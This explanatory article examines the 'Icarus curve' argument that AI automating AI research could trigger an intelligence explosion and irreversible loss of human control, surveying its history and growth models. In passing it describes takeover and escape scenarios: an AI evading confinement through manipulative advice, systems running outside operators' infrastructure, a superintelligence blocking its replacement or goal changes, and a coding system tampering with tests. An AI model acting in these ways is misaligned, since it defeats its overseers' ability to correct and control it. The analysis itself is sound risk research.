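# The Icarus curve: the argument that self-improving AI leads to a rapid rise in capability and a permanent loss of human control

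## What does the Icarus curve argument say?

The Icarus curve is a name for an argument about what happens once artificial intelligence (AI) does the work of improving AI. Each generation of systems would build a better one, at a quickening pace, until machines far surpassed people at nearly every kind of thinking. At some point during that rise, the machines would stop doing what people tell them, and people would have no way to regain control. Most writers call the rise an "intelligence explosion" and what follows "loss of control". The idea goes back to the early 1950s.

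For decades the argument was about machines that nobody knew how to build, but it now concerns a handful of companies whose staff already hand most of their coding and a growing share of their research to AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is a prominent recent statement of the argument. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, along with the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers. All of them wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

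In this argument, AI systems that get better and faster at AI research add to the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce then produces better AI systems, which add to it again. Chan and colleagues estimate how large this workforce could become. They start from OpenAI's chips, which can generate about ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments in which language models read and write). They divide this by the roughly half a million tokens that models produced in tests on research tasks of up to eight hours, about a human working day. This gives some 20 million researcher-equivalents, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. The calculation assumes AI systems that match expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's, so it is not evidence that automating research will succeed.

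Set out as premises, the argument has five steps.

1. AI systems come to do most AI research.
2. The resulting loop accelerates, so that each stretch of progress takes less time than the one before.
3. The acceleration carries AI capability far past the human level.
4. The resulting systems stop following human instructions, and nobody halts the process in time.
5. People cannot regain control.

None of these premises follows from the one before it. AI could do all AI research and progress could still slow down, if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the automated workforce. An accelerating loop could also end too early. Chan and colleagues accept that physical and computational limits must stop it at some point, and premise 3 requires that point to be well above the human level. Premise 4 makes a claim about people as well as machines, because a disobedient system does limited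 harm if its developers quickly switch it off. Premise 5 distinguishes the argument from ordinary warnings about technology, because people kept the power to clean up and write new rules after reactors melted down and banks collapsed.

Many summaries combine the steps. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2026), which criticizes the standard account, describes it as the claim that an AI that could improve itself would do so, since greater capability helps with almost any goal, and would continue until the resulting agents were superintelligent and impossible to control. That version assumes the AI wants to improve itself, which the five premises don't require. A company can assign research to AI systems as it does to staff, and the loop will continue whether or not the systems want anything, provided they don't refuse or sabotage the work. Doubts about what AI systems would want therefore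 apply mostly to premise 4.

### Speed and control

Premises 1 to 3 concern speed, premises 4 and 5 concern control, and either half could be true without the other.

Suppose that AI passes the human level within a year and goes on doing exactly what its owners ask. There would be an intelligence explosion but no loss of control in the sense meant here, because some human would still be giving the orders. The Icarus curve argument would therefore fail at its fourth step. The outcome could still be bad. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, lists several dangers, including takeover by AI and takeover by whichever people control the superintelligent systems. Chan and colleagues likewise treat the erosion of checks on power, within and between states and companies, as a separate risk.

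People could lose control even if AI improved over decades, at the pace of an ordinary technology. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a society could hand over one decision after another to automated systems until it could not do without them, and lose effective control in the process. The argument's conclusion could therefore come true even if its second step, an explosion in capability, never happened.

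Time links the two halves of the argument, the rapid rise in capability and the loss of control. Chan and colleagues point out that as people drop out of AI research, they lose both the opportunities and the expertise to find and fix problems, and that a faster rise leaves society less time to steer or adapt. On this view, speed makes premise 4 more likely but doesn't establish it. So evidence that progress will stay slow counts against the argument as stated but doesn't rule out a loss of control, and even firm proof of a coming rapid rise wouldn't settle whether humans would lose control.

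### The name

In the Greek myth, Daedalus builds wings of feathers and wax so that he and his son Icarus can escape from Crete. Icarus ignores his father's warning and flies too near the sun, the wax melts, and he falls into the sea. In the argument, AI capability rises and human control falls. The name can be misleading, because Icarus himself rises and then falls, whereas in the argument AI capability keeps rising and does not overshoot and crash like share prices after a bubble.

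The name is rare, and its origin is unclear. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by the economist Tom Cunningham, lists who coined which term in this debate across 28 publications from 1965 to 2026. It does not include "Icarus curve", although it includes terms that only their inventors used. The name is unrelated to the "Icarus paradox", the management scholar Danny Miller's term for firms that fail by overdoing what made them successful.

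### The basic terms

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn build even better ones. For example, an AI system might find a cheaper way to train AI. Its developer then uses that method to train the next system, which is more capable and finds a bigger saving. The process doesn't require a single program to edit its own code, as older discussions often pictured. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately describe a population of AI systems that together design the next generation.

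Self-improvement is recursive only if it raises the system's capacity to improve, not just its performance at some task. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits this distinction to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A chess program that gets stronger by playing against itself improves only at chess, whereas a system that gets better at designing training methods also gets better at improving itself.

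Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds that this point has not arrived and is not inevitable. In a newsletter passage that Cunningham quotes, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and one of Chan's co-authors, calls this the "maximalist" version and contrasts it with a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of the AI laboratories begins to compound. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the laboratories and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. The definition used here covers both versions. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the process has no exact starting moment, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he still finds it useful to speak of a point at which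 it is clearly under way, with people increasingly out of the loop and each advance hastening the next.

An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. For example, one would have occurred if AI had sped up research enough to fit everything AI developers achieved between 2023 and 2026 into the months from January to March of a single year. Recursive improvement does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues give the example of computer chips, which have powered better tools for designing chips for decades without causing a comparable acceleration.

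Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every cognitive domain. A system that outdid the best physicists, lawyers, generals and novelists at their own work would qualify. A chess engine doesn't, because it can only play chess, even though it beats every human player. Many systems could fall between these two, with uneven abilities. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics or computer security long before it does so generally, which would give society more time to respond.

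Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Suppose a company wants working software and rewards a coding system whenever its programs pass a set of tests. The system may learn to tamper with the tests. Even a skilled system with no ill will can do this, because it pursues passed tests rather than working software. Such misalignment can be only a nuisance, as long as somebody notices and can correct it.

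Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Chan and colleagues give the example of systems that keep running outside their operators' infrastructure and form networks that are hard to contain. If the operators track down every copy within a week, they have lost control and regained it. The loss counts as irreversible when no realistic path to regaining control remains. Premise 5 is only about irreversible loss.

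In Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a transition after which "we no longer have a say in what happens", because the system is capable enough to achieve its objectives whether or not they match ours. People might not notice this moment. Mowshowitz distinguishes between two events to forecast: the point of no return, after which human decisions make no practical difference to the outcome, and a visible takeover, in which the machines are plainly in charge.

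### From Turing to Bostrom

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, reached the argument's conclusion before anyone had worked out the self-improvement loop. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) said that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. They would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and people should expect them to take control at some stage, much as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. This covers premise 3 and half of premise 4, but the machines in this passage improve by learning and talking, not by designing better machines.

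I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, supplied that step. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, dates the idea of the explosion to a report Good wrote in 1959. In that report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) reasoned that a good enough machine could be used to design a better one, and that at that point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that it would be important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good was thus already treating the speed of improvement and the control of the machines as separate questions.

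In the famous 1965 version of the argument, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. People would never have to invent anything again after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who quote the passage often omit this condition, a complaint made in a Gizmodo article, and the sentence then reads as a plain promise, although it depends on a control problem that Good left unsolved. The condition is also a little circular, because a machine's advice on how to control it is worth having only if people can already trust the machine. Good was still hopeful. His paper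 opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he thought it more likely than not that one would exist before 2000.

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge took Good's proviso more seriously than Good had. He thought Good had recognized the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Such a machine would not be humanity's tool, Vinge argued, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence to create still greater intelligence on ever shorter timescales, in "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". He wrote that he would be surprised if this began before 2005 or after 2030.

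Vinge's lasting addition was a set of reasons why the obvious safeguards would fail. One safeguard is to lock the machine up and use only its answers. Vinge compares the machine to a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have almost two years to think for every minute that passed outside, and would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Another safeguard is to build rules into the machine's mind, but rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. Bans would fail for a similar reason, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. These arguments support the second half of premise 4, that nobody halts the process in time. The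 confinement argument is weaker than the others. It shows that a much faster thinker would have plenty of time to look for a way out, but it assumes that one exists.

Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow stood for almost half a century before anyone in this line of writers tried to quantify it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much additional cognitive ability a system gains when it uses its ability to make better minds, and called this the returns on cognitive reinvestment. He compared it to a nuclear pile, whose behavior depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If the equivalent number for AI is below one, the result is an "intelligence fizzle", in which each round of improvement brings less than the last and millions of artificial geniuses achieve little more than a single one.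 If it is slightly above one, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and people have some chance to react. If it is well above one, a system quickly improves its own software without waiting for new chip factories, and far surpasses everyone else. This framing made Premise 2 a claim that evidence could in principle settle.

Yudkowsky separated the question of control from the question of speed more strictly than most. He wrote in a footnote that whether an AI's gaining great power is good or bad depends on its goals, and that a rapid rise is neither "necessarily a bad thing, nor inevitably a good one". The nuclear comparison also contains a hint of premise 5. Physicists restrained the first pile with rods that absorb neutrons, and uranium does not try to push the rods back out, whereas a rational agent tries to get round obstacles.

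Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, put the argument together in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). An early AI could design a better version of itself, and the process might continue until it produced superintelligence. According to *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Bostrom distinguished this route from others, such as simulating a whole brain, enhancing human biology and linking brains to computers, and distinguished slow takeoffs from fast ones. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom also explicitly argued the last premise, that people would probably get only one chance, because a superintelligence with unfriendly goals would stop them from replacing it or changing its goals.

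Later writers have kept that claim at the centre of the argument. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, a 2025 explainer, describes the explosion as a point of no return, where people who lose control of AI systems will be unable to regain it. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in the same year, "If we lose control, we cannot revert to a safer configuration." Chan and colleagues are more guarded, writing that people could lose control, that the results could at the extreme include human extinction, and that "the window for action may close" once an explosion begins.

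## When would AI that improves AI speed up instead of slowing down?

Premise 2, that the loop accelerates, is true if the automated workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Ideas usually do get harder to find. Chan and colleagues point to computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where keeping progress steady has required more and more researchers as the easy discoveries ran out.

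Most quantitative models of this question leave out new chips, because chip factories take years to build, whereas a company can use an improved AI system for research almost at once. They therefore describe a software intelligence explosion, in which better algorithms, data and code alone drive the acceleration.

### The standard model

Let S stand for the level of AI software. When S doubles, AI systems can do the same work with half the computing power. Let I stand for cumulative research effort, which is all the work that has gone into improving the software so far, counted in researcher-years for example. In suitable units, the model assumes that

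S = I^r

The exponent r measures the returns to research effort. It is the number of times the software's efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes the software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, cumulative effort must quadruple to make the software twice as efficient.

While people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation it grows with the software itself, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Effort then accumulates at the rate

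dI/dt = cS

where c is a constant that depends on the number of chips. These two equations make up the feedback loop.

Doubling S means multiplying I by 2^(1/r). The new effort required is a fixed multiple of the effort already spent, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last. Since twice as many researchers are now available to supply it, each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last. Calculus gives the same result, because the growth rate of S is proportional to S^(1 − 1/r), which rises with S only if r is above 1.

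When r is below 1, the work grows faster than the workforce. The software never stops improving in this model, but its growth rate falls towards zero. When r is exactly 1, the work and the workforce grow equally fast and every doubling of the software takes the same time, which is exponential growth. When r is above 1, the workforce grows faster than the work, and each doubling takes less time than the last.

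Suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes 6 months. The later ones then take the following times, in months.

| r | 2nd doubling | 5th doubling | 10th doubling | First ten together | All doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.1 | 12.0 | 28.5 | 148 | no limit |
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 60 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 38 | 55 |
| 1.5 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0.75 | 26 | 29 |

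Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. That takes more than twelve years if r is 0.8 and a little over two years if r is 1.5. Measurements of AI progress are too rough to reliably tell the two cases apart early on, when the second doubling takes 7 months in the slow case and about 5 in the fast one.

For r above 1, the number in the last column is finite even though the doublings never end, because each term in the sum is a fixed fraction of the one before. With r at 1.5, the terms are 6, 4.8, 3.8 and so on, and they add up to 6 / (1 − 0.794), or about 29 months. The software would pass every level before that date. On a graph, the curve rises towards a vertical line that it never crosses, called a vertical asymptote or, by mathematicians, also a singularity.

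No real process can do this. Physical and computational limits on the loop mean that r in the model must eventually drop below 1, though Chan and colleagues say it is uncertain how far off those limits are. Some problems also have to be solved in sequence, and hardware can only run so fast. The model includes neither restriction, so starting it with an infinite workforce gives infinite progress immediately.

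The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI capability to become literally infinite. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, compares the model to exponential growth, which describes a young animal population well until crowding flattens the curve into an S shape. A curve that heads for infinity could likewise fit AI progress for a short time but across a very large range of capability. Something outside the model must then start to determine the pace of progress before the date of the asymptote.

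The standard model adapts an equation that the growth economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain how researchers produce new technology in an economy where ideas get harder to find. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is one of several recent works that model AI progress with equations of this type. The simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simplifies the problem by attributing half of recent AI progress to software, holding computing power constant, and setting research labour in proportion to the software level.

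That proportion is exact only when the software improves by needing less compute to run, because the same chips then support proportionally more researchers. If it needs less compute to train, a company can train a more capable system with the same compute, but nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and says that nobody has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion. He still regards the model as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent whenever that was more productive.

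### What the data say about r

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has made several of the estimates of r. Its *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* looked at software research in general, which is arguably the closest stand-in for AI research. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 Epoch AI article, Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three subfields of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and language models.

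They measured research effort by counting the papers published in each subfield, using OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications. They measured results using existing estimates of how fast algorithms had become more efficient. For example, if 2025 models need a third of the computing power that 2024 models needed for the same performance, the software is three times as efficient.

The data included only an average growth rate for each subfield, with no year-by-year record, so simply fitting a curve was not possible. The estimates of r came from Bayesian inference, which started with a wide range of possible values and gave more weight to those that matched the observed trend. The central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold for acceleration.

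The estimates are very uncertain. For language models, which had the highest central estimate, the 90% credible interval (the range with a 90% chance of containing the true value, if the model is right) runs from about 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two subfields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend below 1, so the data there are compatible with progress that fades.

These intervals also don't cover errors in the data or the model. Counting only papers on language processing leaves out ideas from other fields. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, a technique that owes much to work in computer vision. But counting every vision paper would include too many, because most of them did nothing for language models. Ho and Whitfill also had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, although models that reason step by step may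 have made it improve faster.

They checked this with a second estimate, based on OpenAI's inputs between 2022 and 2025. The company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient each year. r is the growth in efficiency divided by the growth in inputs, both measured in logarithms. If computing power gets two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of OpenAI's research spending, r is about 0.96. That is just below the threshold, and well below the estimate of 1.9 for language models based on counts of papers. But OpenAI also learns from academic research, which probably grows more slowly than the company does. Including that research would lower the growth in inputs and raise r.

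A more important adjustment accounts for computing power. In the past, it grew along with the number of researchers, but in a software intelligence explosion only the number of researchers would grow. Ho and Whitfill's simple penalty for this cuts every estimate to a third of its value, which puts them all below 1. The right size for the penalty is disputed, but the range of 1.2 to 1.9 doesn't include one.

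Chan and colleagues describe reasons why estimates of r could be too high or too low. Some software improvements, such as the transformer, bring large gains in big training runs but only small gains in small ones. Estimates from years when training runs grew quickly may therefore count gains from more chips as gains from software, which makes r look too high. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools for it to use, and this makes r look too low. Undervaluing talent would have the same effect, and estimates may do this because no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace one genius.

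The published estimates therefore don't settle whether the true value is above or below 1. They do rule out the confident view that diminishing returns must stop the loop, as well as Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Ho and Whitfill think more statistical analysis of the same records would add little, and propose experiments instead. A company could randomly give its researchers different amounts of computing power and count the useful innovations each group produced. It could also test how often a method that works in small training runs still works in large ones. Such tests at full scale would cost as much as training a leading model, so only a few companies could run them.

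### A tenfold speed-up in about 18 months

The most prominent forecast from these estimates is Chan and colleagues' calculation that the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. Their version of the model splits r into two numbers:

dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × E^λ

E is the amount of research labour at a given moment. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. λ measures how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at the same time. It is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress, and lower if they get in each other's way. The returns to research effort are λ divided by β. In the simpler model above, λ is 1.

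After full automation, E is proportional to S, so the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(λ − β). Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three subfields average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of S then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. The growth rate increases tenfold after about 8.5 doublings.

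The calculation assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone now take to double the efficiency of training. Each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, AI would make as much progress in about five weeks as it now makes in a year.

The calculation assumes that AI systems do all the research from the start, that r stays constant, and that neither computing power nor data limits progress. Keeping r constant is a strong assumption, because 8.5 doublings make the software more than 350 times as efficient, and nobody has data on whether ideas would keep getting harder to find at the same rate over such a range. Jones's equation has been checked against economies whose inputs grow by a few percent a year.

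The value of λ is also doubtful. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, even though one would expect them to duplicate some work. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic and attribute them to limited data, though they hope the ratio r is more reliable than its two parts. If λ is 1 and r is unchanged, each doubling takes about 82% as long as the one before, and the tenfold speed-up arrives after about 23 months instead of 17. With λ still at 1, it takes about three years at the lowest central estimate of r, 1.2, and a little over 14 months at the highest, 1.9. Because the speed-up never comes at r = 1, the conclusion depends much more on r staying above 1 than on its exact value.

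The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and so assumes that handing research over to AI brings no immediate gain. With millions of researcher-equivalents running on one company's chips, progress might jump before the compounding began. The cost of running AI systems may also be falling faster than the cost of training them, and running costs most directly determine how many automated researchers a company can afford.

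### Faster than exponential, but with no asymptote

In the standard model, any growth faster than exponential approaches infinity within a finite time. Ord shows that this happens because the model's equation makes the speed of progress a power of S, and that acceleration alone doesn't imply it.

The time software would take to reach infinity is the sum of the times it spends at each level. If software at level S improves at speed f(S), a small step dS takes time dS / f(S), so the total time is the integral of 1 / f(S) from the starting level to infinity. The curve has a vertical asymptote if this total is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. If f(S) is a power of S, any exponent above 1 meets the condition, even 1.001.

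Now suppose that the speed is proportional to S × log S. This could happen if S measures the number of automated researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as their number grows, because they learn from one another's work. The growth rate then rises without limit. The software grows as an exponential of an exponential, so it eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential curve. But the integral is infinite, so the curve never reaches a vertical asymptote and the software's level is finite at every date.

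The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularize the idea of a technological singularity, preferred this equation for a similar reason. He found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. In the usual models, growth follows this equation only in a narrow case, and it would stop doing so if researchers duplicated slightly more of each other's work. Ord would treat this case as little more than a curiosity if those models didn't leave out the time it takes to go round the loop.

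### Generation time

Generation time is the time between one AI system and the improved successor that takes over its research. Ord borrows the term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

The nuclear pile that Yudkowsky used as a comparison, built in Chicago in 1942, shows how much the time per round matters. Each neutron in the pile led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes. It was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, and the pile needed them to keep going. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases almost instantly, had multiplied by 1.0006 on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times faster with the same multiplication per round.

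The standard model leaves out generation time and treats the loop as continuous, as if every small gain in software went back into research the moment it appeared. In practice, when an AI system finds a better training method, the method produces a better researcher only once someone has used it to train the system's successor.

If the generation time is fixed, a vertical asymptote is impossible, because only a finite number of rounds can take place before any given date and each adds a finite amount. In the earlier example with r = 1.5, the continuous model reaches infinity after 29 months. If better software can join the research only every three months, the software is 3.6 times as good as at the start after a year, compared with 4.9 times in the continuous model. After two years it is 28 times as good, compared with about 190. It is about 140 times as good at month 30 and about 1,660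 times as good by month 36.

The software in this example improves 3.6-fold in the first year, 7.6-fold in the second and 60-fold in the third, which is an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense. A fixed generation time delays the rise and prevents it from reaching infinity in a finite time, but growth still accelerates. Faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote, which is rare in the continuous models, becomes the normal case.

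For an asymptote, generation times have to shrink towards zero quickly enough that they add up to a finite total. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps. If successive generations take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, infinitely many of them fit into one year. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, each is still shorter than the last, but the total time grows without limit. Ord's theorem states that, in this stepwise model, software has a vertical asymptote if and only if the generation times meet the Zeno condition and the total gains grow without limit.

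The size of each gain hardly matters to the theorem. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, there is no asymptote, even when each round multiplies capability by an enormous and fast-growing factor. If the nth round takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 of a year, there is an asymptote even when that round adds only 1/n to capability.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that would speed up. Suppose that AI systems do the research that makes computers faster, and that the first doubling of computer speed takes two years. The systems then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes six months. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, computer speed would become infinite after four years. The argument assumes that designing faster computers never gets harder and that each new generation of chips can be built in less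 time than the last.

Software might shorten its own loop in a similar way. Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that make each successor a little faster to train, but did not suggest this could continue forever. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take seconds, as when an AI agent rewrites the program that feeds it instructions and tools. Improving the first and longest stage of a model's training takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. The fast loops affect only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so their gains would soon run out if nothing else changed.

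If the generation time has a floor, and each round improves capability by about the same percentage, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. Capability first grows exponentially at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the research, rounds get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at the speed of machines. Finally, capability levels off.

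Improvement may stop below the highest level that intelligence can reach. The best possible neural network might be far worse than the best possible design of some other kind, and the best possible silicon chip might be far below what physics allows. Training data may also lack what a system needs to learn some skills. Acceleration alone therefore can't establish premise 3.

Generation time also limits how literally one can take the tenfold calculation. By the end of the calculation, software doubles in efficiency about every two weeks. If a new system still took three months to produce, each would have to be about a hundred times as efficient as its predecessor to keep up that pace. For the calculation to hold, either new systems would have to take much less time to produce by then, or each generation would have to improve on the last by much more than it does now.

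### Recognizing an explosion from measurements

Companies and regulators would like to know from the data whether an explosion has begun, but Ord argues that no finite stretch of data can show a vertical asymptote without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Whether capability would become infinite in a finite time depends on the whole path, because slow growth in one part can be made up in another. Suppose that capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. An observer who knew only the standard model would conclude that an asymptote lay ahead, but if the monthly growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, there is never an asymptote. An r above 1, measured over a few years, is therefore limited evidence for continued acceleration.

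Progress is also hard to judge because whether it is faster than exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. But Elo is logarithmic, so the same record looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A vertical asymptote, where a quantity grows without limit in a finite time, would appear on both scales, because the logarithm of that quantity also grows without limit.

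Some measures of AI progress can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI system makes fewer and fewer mistakes, the average time between mistakes becomes infinite when its reliability reaches 100%. Ord thinks the same could happen to a popular measure from the evaluation group METR, which tracks how long people would take to do the tasks that AI systems can complete. An infinite score would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job.

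He therefore wants evidence on how r changes over time and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments could require leading developers to report their generation times. Chan and colleagues ask for other figures, especially how companies divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running automated researchers. Those budget figures would improve estimates of r.

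A one-time speed-up could also make the pace dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stopped growing, the curve would keep its old shape, but Ord points out that every year would bring what human researchers would have achieved in a decade.

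## What could stop the acceleration?

In the standard model, only the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows the acceleration. Real AI research also needs chips for experiments, data to train on, people for whatever AI systems can't yet do, and time for training runs to finish. Any of these could become a bottleneck, an input or step that does not speed up with the rest and so limits the overall pace. A company might then run millions of automated researchers that spend most of their time waiting. Chan and colleagues think the loop could overcome all these obstacles, though they call the evidence mixed and partly indirect.

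### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test most ideas by training models with and without a proposed change and comparing the results. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of chips for such tests stays fixed while the number of researchers grows rapidly. Whether progress keeps accelerating then depends largely on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. A larger workforce might design its tests more carefully, drop weak ideas sooner and learn more from small models. But an idea might be worth little until somebody has tried it at scale.

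Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, or Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this question into the equation that Chan and colleagues use, dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × E^λ. They make research effort E a combination of labour L and research compute K:

E = (γK^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here γ is the weight of compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. They are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case the scarcer input limits research effort. The following figures show how much research effort grows when only labour grows, with γ set to one half.

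| Growth in labour | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.3-fold | 3.2-fold | 1.8-fold | none |
| 100-fold | 30-fold | 10-fold | 1.98-fold | none |
| 10,000-fold | 2,550-fold | 100-fold | 2.00-fold | none |

With σ at 0.5, even infinite labour could only double the research effort. An explosion would then require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. A fixed team of human researchers would then also set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. With σ above 1, an explosion requires r to exceed 1, which is the usual condition. The tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues calculate therefore depends on labour and compute being substitutes.

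Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If companies respond to that change by using far more compute per employee, compute and labour are substitutes. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and estimated σ at 2.58.

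A second version of the estimate accounts for the growth of frontier models, the most advanced ones at any time. An experiment on a small model may reveal little about a model thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which depends on its research compute divided by the compute in its training runs. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing itself got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they couldn't do without the experiments. The resulting estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

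Data from the same companies and years thus support opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments must grow with frontier training runs. If they must, better software doesn't relieve the shortage of chips, because an advance that makes experiments twice as efficient also lets frontier runs become larger. Experiments then have to grow to match, and the chips support no more near-frontier experiments than before. If small tests stay informative, the same advance doubles the number of useful tests. Eth and Davidson have this second possibility in mind when they suggest that algorithmic improvements could keep making experiments faster.

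Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. The second version is about the number of near-frontier experiments, which this assumption fixes in advance, and they warn that the version's result "could be badly wrong". In the first version, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but in their model a value below 1 stops the explosion.

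The best reply to the compute objection is that researchers can already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones. If their skill at this stayed the same, it would multiply the number of useful experiments only once, which would not change Whitfill and Wu's conclusion. But if automated researchers kept getting better at it, the number of useful experiments would grow as the software improved. Chan and colleagues also mention methods that rely less on compute and advances that need no experiments. They say only more data can settle the question.

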